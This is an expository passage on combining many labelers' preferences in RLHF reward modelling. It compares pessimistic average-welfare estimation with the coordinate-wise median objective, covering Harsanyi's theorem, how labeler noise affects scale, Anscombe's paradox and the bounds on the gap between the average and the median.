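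The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. The last is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains the true weights, because a worst-case value can't exceed the true one. Only the first bracket is left, and it involves only the best policy:

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2f\,\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

So the labeler's comparisons need to cover the best policy, but not all the others. This coverage isn't enough for a designer who maximizes the estimated reward without a penalty, because the last bracket can be large if the chosen policy looks good only because of an error in a poorly tested direction. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this unpenalized policy has an expected gap of at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are, while the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They also show that no algorithm can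 beat the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case over problems where the best policy has a given level of coverage.

The designer can also improve coverage before collecting any answers. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) selects the pairs to send to labelers using optimal design, a statistical technique for choosing informative measurements. Comparing two replies with almost the same features provides little information about any weight, even if both replies are excellent.

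Nobody can compute the exact minimum over the ellipsoid when the rewards are neural networks. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near the kind of replies that people have judged. This substitute is crude when labelers saw different pairs, because the penalty is the same no matter which labeler's preferences are uncertain.

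### From one labeler to the average

With $k$ labelers, the designer fits $\hat\theta_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ for each and needs all $k$ ellipsoids to contain the true weights at once. Allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/k$ changes the radius only to

$$f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The pessimistic average welfare of a policy is then

$$\hat W(\pi) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\Big(\langle\hat\theta_i, z_\pi\rangle - f\,\|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}\Big),$$

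and repeating the three-bracket argument gives

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2f}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}} \le 2f\max_i\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest average welfare. The gap goes to zero as each labeler gives more comparisons, provided that every labeler's comparisons cover $\pi^*$. If a labeler never judged a pair that differs in bluntness, the designer can't tell how much that labeler values a blunt policy.

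Suppose all three labelers saw the 90/10 mix of pairs and the estimates are exactly right. With a radius of 0.5, the pessimistic policy has accuracy 1 but bluntness 0.27, because the penalty for bluntness is large. It loses 0.73 of average welfare because of this caution. With a radius of 0.2, which requires about six times as many comparisons, it has the correct bluntness of 1.

Taking the minimum in every ellipsoid is probably too cautious, because it assumes the worst about all the labelers at once, whereas independent errors partly cancel in an average. With equal coverage, the typical error of the averaged weights is closer to $\sqrt{d/nk}$ than to $\sqrt{d/n}$, at least until the small bias of maximum likelihood estimates becomes the larger source of error.

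In the example, the penalty also pulls bluntness toward zero, because it vanishes at $z=0$. Comparisons don't fix a zero point, so Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from every policy's feature expectation. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best under known weights, but it does change which policies the penalty discourages.

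### Sharing structure between labelers

The features of a language model's reply may number in the thousands, which is more than the number of comparisons most people will make. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, deal with this by assuming that labelers differ in only a few ways. They write

$$\theta_i = U\alpha_i,$$

where $U$ is an unknown $d\times r$ matrix shared by everyone and $\alpha_i$ contains $r$ personal weights. A thousand features might combine into three underlying traits, for example, with each labeler weighing the traits differently. The researchers fit $U$ and all the $\alpha_i$ together by maximum likelihood, so everybody's answers help to identify the traits, but each person keeps their own reward. A "labeler" in this method can also be a group whose members answer on its behalf.

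Up to a constant, the radius becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\left(r^2+\frac{dr^2\log d}{k}+\log(k/\delta)\right)}.$$

With 1,000 features, three traits and 1,000 labelers, the first two terms add up to about 71, compared with 1,000 for separate estimation. The theorem requires the labelers to vary enough to reveal all the traits. It also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d+\log(k/\delta)$, so it doesn't cover labelers who give fewer comparisons than there are features, although sharing should help them most.

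Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 features, three traits and 24 parties, varying the minimum number of comparisons per party from 150 to 3,000. Joint estimation did better than separate estimation throughout. Ignoring constants, the two bounds would not have predicted this, because the relevant terms are about 38 for joint estimation and 24 for separate estimation. The theory may therefore understate the benefit of joint estimation. Pooled training still had a substantial gap at every sample size, even when each party had the same total weight.

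In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) replace the matrix $U$ with a more general learned function of the pretrained model's features, and allow links between reward and choice other than Bradley-Terry. When there is too little data to fit a model for each person, they sort people into clusters and fit one model per cluster. This makes the estimates less noisy, but they miss whatever is particular to one member of a cluster.

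Park and colleagues combine the fitted rewards to get a single policy, using a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They also bound the amount of data needed. In another setting they consider, labelers divide probability among the possible answers instead of picking one. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, their rule for combining these probabilities is equivalent to combining the rewards.

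### Nash and egalitarian welfare

The designer can also use the ellipsoids with objectives other than average welfare. Zhong and colleagues analyze egalitarian welfare, which is the utility of the worst-off labeler, and Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the utilities. They obtain the same rate of error for these two objectives as for the average, measuring each gap in its own objective.

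Maximizing average welfare and maximizing egalitarian welfare can lead to very different policies. At accuracy 1 and bluntness $b$, labelers 1 and 2 get $1-b$ and labeler 3 gets $1+5b$. The average is highest at $b=1$, while egalitarian welfare is highest at $b=0$, where all three get 1.

Nash welfare requires positive utilities, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant $C_0$ to every reward. In this example the Nash optimum is $b=(1+C_0)/5$, up to a maximum of 1. If $C_0$ is zero and the designer considers only policies that give everyone positive utility, the optimum is $b=0.2$. If $C_0$ is 4 or more, it is $b=1$, the same as for average welfare. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. Their analysis requires $C_0$ to exceed the product of the maximum lengths of the weight and feature vectors, which is about 7.2 here.

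### Harsanyi's argument for the average

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries, and those of whoever decides for the group, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He also assumed that the decision-maker is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in the group is. He proved that the decision-maker must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

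The proof is short in the linear model. Policies with the same feature expectation leave every labeler indifferent, so the designer must value a policy through $z_\pi$ alone. Randomizing between two policies averages their feature expectations, so a designer who follows expected utility theory ranks policies by $\langle w, z_\pi\rangle$ for some vector $w$. Now take any change $x$ in the feature expectation that makes no difference to any labeler, so that $\langle\theta_i,x\rangle=0$ for all $i$. The designer must be indifferent too, which means $\langle w,x\rangle=0$. A vector that is orthogonal to every such $x$ has to be a combination of the labelers' weights:

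$$w=\sum_{i=1}^k c_i\theta_i.$$

If the designer also never opposes a change that no labeler opposes, one can choose all the $c_i$ to be non-negative.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about the decision-maker. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a benefit seems better than giving it to one of them outright, even though the sum of expected utilities is the same. A designer who prefers the coin toss because it gives both people a fair chance violates the axioms.

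Applying Harsanyi's theorem to preference data also requires assuming that Bradley-Terry rewards match the utilities in the theorem. Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between lotteries, but Bradley-Terry rewards are inferred from how often people contradict themselves when comparing definite replies. The two can differ because somebody can compare replies carelessly and still have clear attitudes to risk.

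The theorem also does not determine the weights $c_i$. Harsanyi supported equal weights by imagining an observer who is equally likely to be any member of the group. This observer has to compare how much labeler 1 values a gentle policy with how much labeler 3 values a blunt one, and the theorem does not provide that comparison.

### Consistency and intensity

Choice data don't provide this comparison. Suppose labeler $i$ has utilities $u_i$ and a personal noise level $\tau_i$, and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma\big((u_i(a)-u_i(b))/\tau_i\big)$. The data then determine only $u_i/\tau_i$. Zhu and colleagues mention a noise parameter of this kind and set it to 1. This is harmless with a single labeler, since rescaling one person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that person, but with several labelers it can change which policy has the highest average welfare.

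Suppose two replies differ by one unit of some feature. One labeler chooses the reply with more of it 98% of the time, and another chooses the reply with less of it 73% of the time. Their fitted weights are +4 and −1, so the average is +1.5, which favors the first labeler's preference. But the data would be the same if both cared equally and the second were four times as noisy, which would make the true average zero. The data would also be the same if the second labeler cared four times as much and were sixteen times as noisy, which would make the true average negative.

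The same doubt applies to the blunt policy. If labeler 3 is five times less noisy than the other two, labeler 3's true weights are (0.2, 1) rather than (1, 5). The average weight on bluntness is then −1/3, and the gentlest policy is best.

Steady labelers have the most influence on the average, and their weights are also the hardest to estimate. After 100 comparisons of this pair, the standard error is about 0.75 for the labeler at +4 and 0.23 for the one at −1. About one time in six, the labeler at +4 gives the same answer in all 100 comparisons. The likelihood then has no finite maximum, so the designer's cap on the size of the weights determines how much influence this labeler has. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can also deliberately overstate their preferences to gain influence over the average.

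A designer can accept the fitted scale, but this assumes that all labelers are equally noisy for a given difference in welfare, which is hard to believe when they differ in attention and reading skill. The usual alternative is to normalize each labeler's weights before averaging, but the result depends on the normalization method.

| Scale used for the three labelers | Average weight on bluntness | Bluntness chosen | Assumption |
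|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | +1 | 1 | Everyone is equally noisy |
| Every weight vector has length 1 | −0.14 | −1 | Everyone cares equally about the features overall |
| Every labeler's utility runs from 0 (worst policy) to 1 (best) | −0.03 | −1 | Everyone has the same amount at stake |

Setting the length to 1 makes the outcome depend on units. If the designer recorded bluntness from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, every weight on it would halve, and the normalized average would become slightly positive.

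The 0-to-1 scale doesn't depend on units, but it depends on which policies are available. If the designer added policies that nobody would want, with accuracy as low as −3, labelers 1 and 2 would have proportionally more at stake in accuracy. Their normalized weights on bluntness would shrink by more than labeler 3's, and the average weight would turn positive. The scale also gives a person who barely cares about the chatbot's replies as much influence as one who depends on them.

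Another option is to assume that everyone values one feature equally and measure the others against it. Using accuracy as that feature leaves the three labelers' weights unchanged and makes the policy blunt. The assumption is at least explicit, but it exaggerates the other preferences of anyone who cares little about accuracy.

Nash welfare seems to avoid the problem, because multiplying one labeler's utilities by a positive number multiplies every policy's geometric mean by the same factor and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Zhong and colleagues give this as an advantage. The average lacks this property, but adding a constant to one labeler's utilities doesn't change which policy maximizes the average, while it can change which policy maximizes Nash welfare.

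However, the constant $C_0$ added in their algorithm removes the advantage, because a change in a labeler's noise rescales the fitted weights but not $C_0$. With $C_0=0$, changing labeler 3's weights from (1, 5) to (0.2, 1) leaves the Nash policy's bluntness at 0.2. With $C_0$ above 7.2, as their analysis requires, the same change moves the Nash policy from the bluntest available to the gentlest.

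## The median objective and the policies it selects

The average of the labelers' weights depends on each labeler's scale, which comparisons don't determine. A median depends mostly on the order of the weights, so the scale matters less. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle weight for each feature separately:

$$\theta_{\text{med},j} = \text{med}(\theta_{1j},\dots,\theta_{kj}), \qquad j=1,\dots,d.$$

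The designer then looks for the policy that maximizes $\langle\theta_{\text{med}}, z_\pi\rangle$, as if $\theta_{\text{med}}$ were a single person's reward parameter.

### Two gentle labelers and a blunt one

The three labelers' weights on accuracy and bluntness are (1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 5). Taking the median of each weight separately gives (1, −1), and the best policy under those weights is accurate and as gentle as possible.

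| Objective | Weights | Policy selected | Utilities of labelers 1, 2 and 3 | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 6 | 2 |
| Median | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2, 2, −4 | 0 |

The policy selected by the median objective would win a vote against the one selected by the average objective, since labelers 1 and 2 each prefer it by 2 units. But labeler 3 prefers the average objective's policy by 10 units, so that policy has higher total welfare. The median objective's policy has a suboptimality gap of 2, even though the designer knows every weight exactly.

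The median would be −1 whatever weight Labeler 3 put on bluntness. The gap would be 332 if that weight were 500, and zero if it were below 2, because the average would then favor gentleness too.

This insensitivity is useful when the designer doesn't trust the scale. If labeler 3 is merely five times steadier than the others, with true weights of (0.2, 1), the median's policy stays the same, as it does under each of the normalizations that switched the average's policy from bluntest to gentlest. Steady labelers also cause less trouble in estimation, because their answers make the sign of a weight clear even when they leave its size undetermined.

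With an even number of labelers, the median is usually the average of the two middle values. For two labelers at −1 and 5, this gives 2, the same as the average, so the labelers' scales matter again. Always taking the lower middle value avoids this but favors one side in a tie. The examples below have an odd number of labelers.

### Setting each feature independently

In the example, the designer could combine any level of accuracy with any level of bluntness. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the same in general. Their hyperrectangle assumption requires the feature expectations of the available policies to form a box with sides parallel to the feature axes. If each feature runs from −1 to 1, the designer can maximize

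$$\langle\theta_{\text{med}}, z\rangle = \sum_{j=1}^d \theta_{\text{med},j}\, z_j$$

one term at a time, by setting $z_j$ to 1 where the median weight is positive and to −1 where it is negative. (If the median weight is zero, the designer needs a tie-breaking rule.) Only the signs of the median's coordinates matter, and each sign is the result of a majority vote among the labelers on whether more of that feature is good. Multiplying all of a labeler's weights by the same positive number changes none of that labeler's votes, so it doesn't change the policy.

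Few real policy classes are likely to satisfy the assumption exactly, as a theorem by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* helps to show. They consider prompts with two possible replies each, and measure how far a policy moves the average features from what a random choice between the replies would give. They prove that the achievable movements form a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments together. Each prompt contributes one segment, which points along the difference between the two replies' features. Every segment's direction reappears as an edge of the zonotope, and the edges of a box are all parallel to the axes, so the zonotope is a box only if each prompt's two replies differ in a single feature.

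The assumption fails if the more accurate reply is also the blunter one on even one prompt. To choose between the replies to that prompt, the designer has to compare the sizes of the median weights on accuracy and bluntness, because their signs are no longer enough.

The assumption requires the replies to a prompt to include every combination of the extreme feature values possible for that prompt. A language model can write a huge number of replies to each prompt, which makes this more plausible. The assumption may roughly hold for tone and formality, but it is hard to believe for completeness and brevity.

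Richer features tend to make this problem worse. Suppose the designer adds the product of accuracy and bluntness as a third feature. If average accuracy and average bluntness are both at their maximum of 1, then every reply scores 1 on both, so the average product must also be 1 and the designer can't set it to −1.

The usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model is another obstacle. When the policy can move only a little, the feature expectations it can reach form roughly an ellipsoid, which has no corners. Suppose three labelers have weights (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), so that the median is (2, 2). On a square, the median's policy is (1, 1). On a disk of radius 1, it is (0.71, 0.71), the point in the direction of the median. Now multiply the third labeler's weights by ten. The median becomes (2, 3), and the policy on the square is still (1, 1), but the policy on the disk moves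 to (0.55, 0.83). The third labeler, who cares mostly about the first feature, is worse off on the disk because of the larger scale.

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted policy classes to future work, so for now, results that use only the signs of the median describe an idealized case in which the designer faces no trade-offs between features.

### Other medians

"Median" can also mean the median of the labelers' utilities for a policy, the median of their utility differences on a pair of outputs, or the geometric median of their weights. With the two gentle labelers and the blunt one, all of these medians select the gentle policy, because two of the three labelers are identical. The medians select different policies in an example with more varied labelers.

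Suppose a chatbot has three optional habits. It can cite sources, add a worked example, and end with a summary. Each feature runs from −1 (never) to 1 (always), and the designer can set each one freely. Labelers A, B and C each want one habit and find the other two slightly annoying:

$$\theta_A = (1,-0.1,-0.1), \quad \theta_B = (-0.1,1,-0.1), \quad \theta_C = (-0.1,-0.1,1).$$

| Objective | Policy selected | Utilities of A, B and C | Average welfare |
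|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | (1, 1, 1) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Geometric median of the weights | (1, 1, 1) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Median utility | (1, 1, −1), or the same with another habit dropped | 1, 1, −1.2 | 0.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median of the weights | (−1, −1, −1) | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | −0.8 |

Maximizing the median utility means choosing the policy that does best for the middle labeler, much as some voting systems elect the candidate with the highest median grade. In the example, this policy gives two labelers what they want, to the detriment of the third. The median depends on the constant in each labeler's utility, which comparisons don't determine. It is also awkward to maximize. For every possible bare majority of labelers, a direct method finds the policy that maximizes the lowest utility among its members. There are three such majorities with three labelers,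 but about 300 million with 31.

The median of the utility differences on a pair of outputs is positive when most labelers prefer the first output and negative when most prefer the second, so its sign gives the majority vote. A series of such votes may not lead to any best policy. If the chatbot starts with all three habits, A and B would vote to drop the summary, A and C would then vote to drop the worked example, and B and C would then vote to drop the citations. Each vote passes two to one, but everyone likes the final policy, which has none of the habits, less than the original.

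The geometric median is the weight vector with the smallest total distance to the labelers' own weight vectors. In this symmetric example, it equals the average. In general, it is a weighted average of the labelers' vectors with no negative coefficients, so if every labeler prefers one policy to another, it also ranks that policy higher. However, it depends on the labelers' scales and is less resistant to misreporting. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a finding that the geometric median is approximately strategyproof when there are many participants.

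### Why everyone can prefer the opposite policy

The coordinate-wise median does badly in the example because each labeler is outvoted on the one habit they care about and gets their way only on the two they hardly care about. The median weight on every habit is −0.1, which gives a vector (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) unlike any labeler's preferences. Under these weights, the best policy has no habits. That policy is worth −0.8 to each labeler, while the policy with all three habits is worth 0.8 to each.

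The coordinate-wise median therefore scores a change that all three labelers want as worse than no change. A weighted sum of their utilities with non-negative coefficients, as in Harsanyi's theorem, would never do this. The median does meet the even weaker condition that Wojtowicz and colleagues call unanimity, which requires a rule to choose everyone's favorite outcome when all labelers have exactly the same preferences.

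A failure of this kind requires at least three features if the number of labelers is odd and none of their weights is zero. With two features, a majority of labelers agrees with the median's policy on each. Any two majorities share at least one member, and the policy gives that person the best available outcome. With three features, the three majorities may have no member in common. In the example, B and C oppose citations, A and C oppose worked examples, and A and B oppose summaries.

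The number of dimensions also matters in facility location, where the coordinate-wise median has a longer history. People report where they want a new facility, such as a library, and a rule picks the site. According to *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* (2025), if the sites lie in a plane and people want the facility as close as possible, the coordinate-wise median is the only deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and never picks a site when another would be better for some people and worse for none. Its total travel distance is at most $\sqrt2$ times the minimum, and along a line the median achieves the minimum.

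These efficiency guarantees don't hold for labelers. In facility location, each person's loss is their distance from the facility, so everyone loses equally from one more unit of distance. The gentle and blunt labelers disagree about only one feature, so their problem resembles choosing a point on a line, but labeler 3 gains five times as much from a unit of bluntness as each of the others loses. The policy the median selects has an average welfare of 0, compared with a maximum of 2.

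### Paradoxes of voting on one issue at a time

Taking a majority vote on each issue can produce a package that most voters dislike. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a version of this in 1976, in which most voters are on the losing side on most issues. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three proposals. Two voters favor all three proposals, and each of the other three favors a different one and opposes the rest. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, but three of the five voters disagree with two of the three results, so a majority would prefer the opposite of the whole package.

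Baharav and colleagues also analyze voters who each attach their own weights to the issues. Under the hyperrectangle assumption, this is the same problem as the coordinate-wise median. The sign of a labeler's weight on a feature is their vote, and its size is how much the feature matters to them.

Anscombe's paradox affects the average as well. If the five voters' weights are all 1 or −1, the average weight on each issue is 0.2, so the average selects the same package as the median, which gives three voters a utility of −1 and two a utility of 3. Whenever labelers' weights on each feature differ only in sign, the average weight has the majority's sign, so the average and median policies coincide. No other policy can then be better for everyone, because it would also have a higher average utility than the policy that maximizes the average. A failure as bad as the three-habits example therefore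 requires labelers to care about different features.

People often do care about different things. Baharav and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center study that found large partisan differences in how important Americans considered various issues. Those were political issues, and people who rate chatbot replies could differ less.

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, gave a condition that rules out Anscombe's paradox. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) summarizes it as an average majority of at least three quarters across the issues. Baharav and colleagues extend it to voters with personal weights. Each voter's weights are scaled so that their sizes add up to 1. If more than half the voters prefer the opposite package, each of them has more than half of their weight on the losing side, so the losing side has more than a quarter of the total. The paradox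 therefore can't occur when the winning side has at least three quarters. In the example of the three habits, the winning side has only a sixth of the weight.

It is harder to check whether some other policy would beat the median's in a vote. Baharav and colleagues show that, even with equal weights, it is co-NP-hard to check whether the issue-by-issue majority survives a vote against every alternative, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. It is easier to check whether everyone prefers some other policy, because on a box this is a linear program with one constraint per labeler. A designer could run this check and switch to the better policy, but the choice would then depend on the sizes of the reported weights, which labelers can exaggerate.

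*The Price of Majority Support* proposes a compromise between the two by choosing, from the packages that most voters support, the one closest to the issue-by-issue majority. If all voters share the same issue weights, there is always a package that at least ties with its opposite and agrees with the issue-by-issue majority on more than half of the total weight. When weights differ between voters, Baharav and colleagues construct cases with only two sets of weights in which every package that at least ties with its opposite is arbitrarily far from the issue-by-issue majority. In the habits example, the nearest package that beats its opposite keeps two habits and drops one, so it agrees with the median's policy on only one of the three features.

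### Changing the features

The outcome also depends on how the designer describes the replies. Suppose the designer had recorded the average level $m$ of the three habits, together with the amounts $d_1$ and $d_2$ by which citations and worked examples exceed this average. The level of summaries is then $m-d_1-d_2$, so no information is missing. In terms of $m$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, the same three labelers have the weights

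$$\theta'_A = (0.8,\,1.1,\,0), \quad \theta'_B = (0.8,\,0,\,1.1), \quad \theta'_C = (0.8,\,-1.1,\,-1.1).$$

The coordinate-wise median is now (0.8, 0, 0), which rewards only the average level of the habits. The policy that maximizes it has all three habits, whereas the median over the original features selected a policy with none. Each labeler's reward for each reply is unchanged, and so is the set of available policies.

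Under the average, each reply has the same reward in both descriptions, because averaging commutes with any linear change of features. The median commutes with changes that reorder the features, rescale them or reverse their signs, but generally not with changes that mix them.

The hyperrectangle assumption is a partial answer. It rules out the new features, since $m$ can be 1 only if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both zero. If the available policies form a box for some set of features, the edges of the box determine those features up to order, scale and sign, so the designer cannot mix them.

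This answer doesn't help much if no set of features produces a box. The features may come from a hidden layer of a neural network, whose coordinates may not mean anything to a person. The method of Zhong and colleagues, which shares structure between labelers, has a similar difficulty. It writes the weights as $\theta_i = U\alpha_i$, but for any invertible matrix $M$, $UM$ and $M^{-1}\alpha_i$ fit the data equally well. The median of the personal weights $\alpha_i$ therefore depends on which of these versions the algorithm returns. Taking the median of the $\theta_i$ instead removes this ambiguity, but the result still depends on the original features.

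### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

In practice, the designer has the labelers' comparisons, not their weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm for this case, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It combines the coordinate-wise median with pessimism, which ranks each policy by its worst plausible value. The algorithm takes the $k$ labelers' separate datasets, the set of available policies and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, and proceeds as follows.

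1. Fit each labeler's weights by maximum likelihood to get $\hat\theta_i$.
2. Build the confidence ellipsoid $C_i$ of radius $f$ around each estimate, as for the average objective. If a labeler's comparisons never vary in some direction, add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma_i$ so that the ellipsoid stays bounded.
3. Pick one weight vector from each ellipsoid and take the coordinate-wise median. The medians from all possible picks form the set
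$$\mathcal{C} = \{\text{med}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k) : \theta_i \in C_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$
4. Give each policy the lowest value it has under any median in the set,
$$\underline{W}(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}} \langle\theta, z_\pi\rangle.$$
5. Return the policy with the highest $\underline{W}(\pi)$.

The extension to Markov decision processes has the same steps, with comparisons of whole trajectories.

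If step 3 took averages instead of medians, the algorithm would maximize the pessimistic average welfare. The minimum in step 4 would then split into a separate problem for each labeler, each of which has a simple formula. With medians it doesn't split, because whether lowering one labeler's weight lowers the median depends on the other labelers' weights. The set $\mathcal{C}$ generally isn't convex either, so standard methods for convex problems don't apply directly.

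One exact method chooses, for each feature, a bare majority of labelers to push the median in the unfavorable direction. Once these majorities are fixed, the remaining problem is convex. But 11 labelers and 10 features give $462^{10}$ combinations of majorities, more than $10^{26}$, so the method is impractical for all but very small problems. A faster method may exist.

The designer could also replace each ellipsoid with the smallest box around it, which gives every weight its own interval,

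$$\hat\theta_{ij} \pm f\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

The worst median for a feature is then the median of the intervals' lower ends if the policy has a positive amount of the feature, and the median of their upper ends if it has a negative amount. Sorting the ends gives both medians. If the policies also form a box centered on zero, the algorithm sets a feature to 1 if more than half of the labelers' intervals lie entirely above zero, to −1 if more than half lie entirely below, and to 0 otherwise. This version is more cautious than the original because a box of weights contains combinations that the ellipsoid excludes.

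Under either version, caution can keep the algorithm from selecting the policy that a majority of the gentle and blunt labelers prefer. Suppose the labelers saw the same 90/10 mix of pairs as in the example of the pessimistic average, and the estimates are again exactly right. With a radius $f$ of 0.5, the intervals for bluntness extend 1.58 on either side of the estimates. Labelers 1 and 2 could have weights anywhere from −2.58 to 0.58, so the intervals don't establish that a majority dislikes bluntness. The algorithm selects the policy (1, 0), which is accurate and neither blunt nor gentle. With more comparisons and a radius of 0.2, the intervals for labelers 1 and 2 lie between −1.63 and −0.37, and the algorithm selects (1, −1), which is accurate and gentle.

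The extra data improve the policy under the median objective but lower its average welfare. The first policy gives all three labelers a utility of 1, so its average welfare is 1, while the second has an average welfare of 0. With little data, the algorithm chose a conservative policy, which happened to protect labeler 3.

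## How far apart the average and the median lie

The two gentle labelers and the blunt one have an average weight of 1 on bluntness and a median weight of −1, so the gap is 2. They disagree strongly, but strong disagreement doesn't always produce a gap. Suppose three other labelers put weights of −2.46, 1 and 4.46 on bluntness. Their average and median are both 1, so the gap is zero, even though their weights have the same standard deviation as the first group's, 2.83.

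The second group's weights are symmetric around their average, so the average and the median are equal however widely the weights are spread. The first group's weights are skewed. The blunt labeler's weight is 4 above the average, and the two gentle labelers' weights are each 2 below it.

The average and median of skewed weights usually differ, though not always. The weights −4, 0, 0, 1 and 3 are skewed, but their average and median are both zero.

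Weights can be skewed when a feature matters a great deal to a minority and very little to everyone else. Differences in how consistently labelers answer, which make fitted weights hard to compare, can also cause skew. Suppose three labelers' true weights are −1, 1 and 3, so the average and median are both 1. If the third labeler answers twice as consistently as the other two, the fitted weights are −1, 1 and 6, which raises the average to 2 and leaves the median at 1.

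### At most one standard deviation

Let $X$ be the weight that a randomly chosen labeler puts on one feature, with average $\mu$, median $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gap is never larger than the standard deviation. Colin Mallows gave a short proof in 1991:

$$|\mu-m| = |\mathbb{E}[X-m]| \le \mathbb{E}|X-m| \le \mathbb{E}|X-\mu| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^2]} = \sigma.$$

The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, but their sizes can't. The second holds because the median minimizes the average distance to the labelers. If more labelers lie to the right of a point than to its left, moving the point slightly to the right brings it closer to more labelers than it moves away from. The third holds because an average of distances never exceeds their root mean square.

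The bound holds for any finite group of $k$ labelers, if one computes the standard deviation by dividing by $k$, and for any larger population with finite variance.

Some populations come very close to the bound. Suppose a share $q$ of labelers have weight 5 on bluntness and the rest have weight −1. If $q$ is below one half, the median is −1 and the average is $-1+6q$, so the gap is $6q$. The standard deviation is $6\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, which approaches 1 as $q$ approaches one half. In the running example, $q$ is one third and the ratio is 0.71, the highest possible for three labelers.

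If the distribution is unimodal, meaning it has a single peak and falls away on both sides, the gap is at most $\sqrt{3/5}\,\sigma$, or about $0.77\sigma$. This bound is only a little tighter, and a fairly ordinary population reaches it. Suppose half of all labelers don't care whether a reply ends with a summary, and the other half have weights spread evenly between 0 and 4. The median is 0, the average is 1, and the standard deviation is 1.29.

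| Labelers' weights on one feature | Average | Median | Standard deviation | Gap | Gap divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $\mu$ | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential with average 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Standard log-normal | 1.65 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Half at 0, half spread evenly from 0 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.29 | 1 | 0.77 |
| −1 with probability 2/3, 5 with probability 1/3 | 1 | −1 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.71 |

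The exponential distribution has many small positive weights and a few large ones. The log-normal is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal, and it could arise from differences in consistency alone. If all labelers had the same true weight of 1 but their consistency varied by log-normal factors, about a third of them would differ from the typical labeler's consistency by a factor of at least 2.7. The average of their fitted weights would then exceed the median by 0.65. The average and the median are both positive in these two rows, so a designer who can set the feature freely would choose the same policy under either.

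With $d$ features, one can apply the bound to each feature and combine the results. If $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the weights on feature $j$, then

$$\|\theta_{\text{avg}}-\theta_{\text{med}}\|_2 \le \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^d \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^d |\theta_{\text{avg},j}-\theta_{\text{med},j}| \le \sum_{j=1}^d \sigma_j.$$

If every feature has the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the first bound is $\sigma\sqrt d$ and the second is $\sigma d$. For the three labelers who each want a different habit, the average weight on each habit is 0.27 and the median is −0.1. The distance between the two weight vectors is 0.64, below the first bound of 0.90, and the gaps on the three habits add up to 1.1, below the second bound of 1.56.

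The number of labelers doesn't appear in any of these bounds.

### A claim that more labelers close the gap

Kleine Buening and colleagues make a much stronger claim about labelers drawn at random from a population. Lemma A.2, in the appendix to the March 2025 version of their paper, concerns weight vectors drawn independently from one $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian distribution. Roughly, this means that extreme weights are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. According to the lemma, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

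$$\|\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}\|_2 \le C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{k}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and the median and average are those of the $k$ labelers in the sample. With four times as many labelers, the bound on the gap would be half as large. The paper also assumes a limit $B$ on the length of every labeler's weight vector, and bounded weights are always sub-Gaussian, so the lemma would cover every population in the paper. The claim that the median algorithm converges to the policy with the highest average welfare as labelers and comparisons increase depends on this lemma.

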